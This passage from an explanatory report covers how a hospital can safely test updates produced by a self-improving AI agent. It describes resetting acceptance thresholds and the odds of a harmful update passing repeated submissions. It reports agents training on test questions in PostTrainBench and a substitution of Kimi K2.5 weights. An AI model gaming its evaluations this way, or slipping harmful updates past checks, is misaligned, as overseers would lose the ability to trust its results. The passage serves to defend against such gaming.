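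Both automated checks described here appear to use a reference that changes with each update. STABLE's algorithm compares each edit with the model it will be added to, so every edit gets a new allowance of 7 points. Pioneer Agent's limit of two broken answers also resets with each update, so 20 accepted updates could break up to 40 answers. Pioneer Agent restarts from the foundation model, which reduces the risk of accumulated damage, but its rule doesn't limit the total.

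The hospital should therefore keep the starting model and its answers to every test question. If it changes the grading software, it has to regrade the old answers too, or it may mistake stricter grading for a loss of ability. When an update is meant to change an answer, for example because a recommended drug dose has changed, the hospital should correct the answer key and regrade both the starting model and the updated one. Comparing each model with the previous one still helps to identify which update caused a loss.

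### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that submits enough updates can get a harmful one past an acceptance check without cheating. If ten harmful updates each have an independent 20 percent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. The hospital can limit the number of submissions and retest the update it selects on a second set of questions that it uses only once. If that update is harmful, it would have a 20 percent chance of passing the second test.

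Access to the questions makes the problem worse, because the agent can train on them or write data to fit them, as the agents in PostTrainBench did. If the benchmark is public, the model may also have seen its questions in pre-training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) warns that such leaks can appear harmless at first but matter more after further training. Private questions written after the model's release are safer, and they should also differ from the tasks the agent learns from. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), for example, lets household agents gain experience on harmless tasks, then tests them on a separate set of harmful instructions.

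The hospital can give the agent a development set for its own experiments and run the acceptance tests on a separate machine. That machine would hold the questions, the grading code and the last accepted model, none of which the agent could read or change. The machine would load the submitted weights itself and compare them with published models, a comparison that would have exposed Kimi K2.5's substitution immediately. If the agent also updates its memory or tools, the tests have to run on the whole agent, because Qwen3-Coder's refusals fell without any change to its weights.

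The machine should report to the agent only whether the update passed. A list of failed questions would help the agent fix real faults but also let it train on the test. Staff can read the failures, add similar examples to the development set, and then replace any acceptance questions this reveals.
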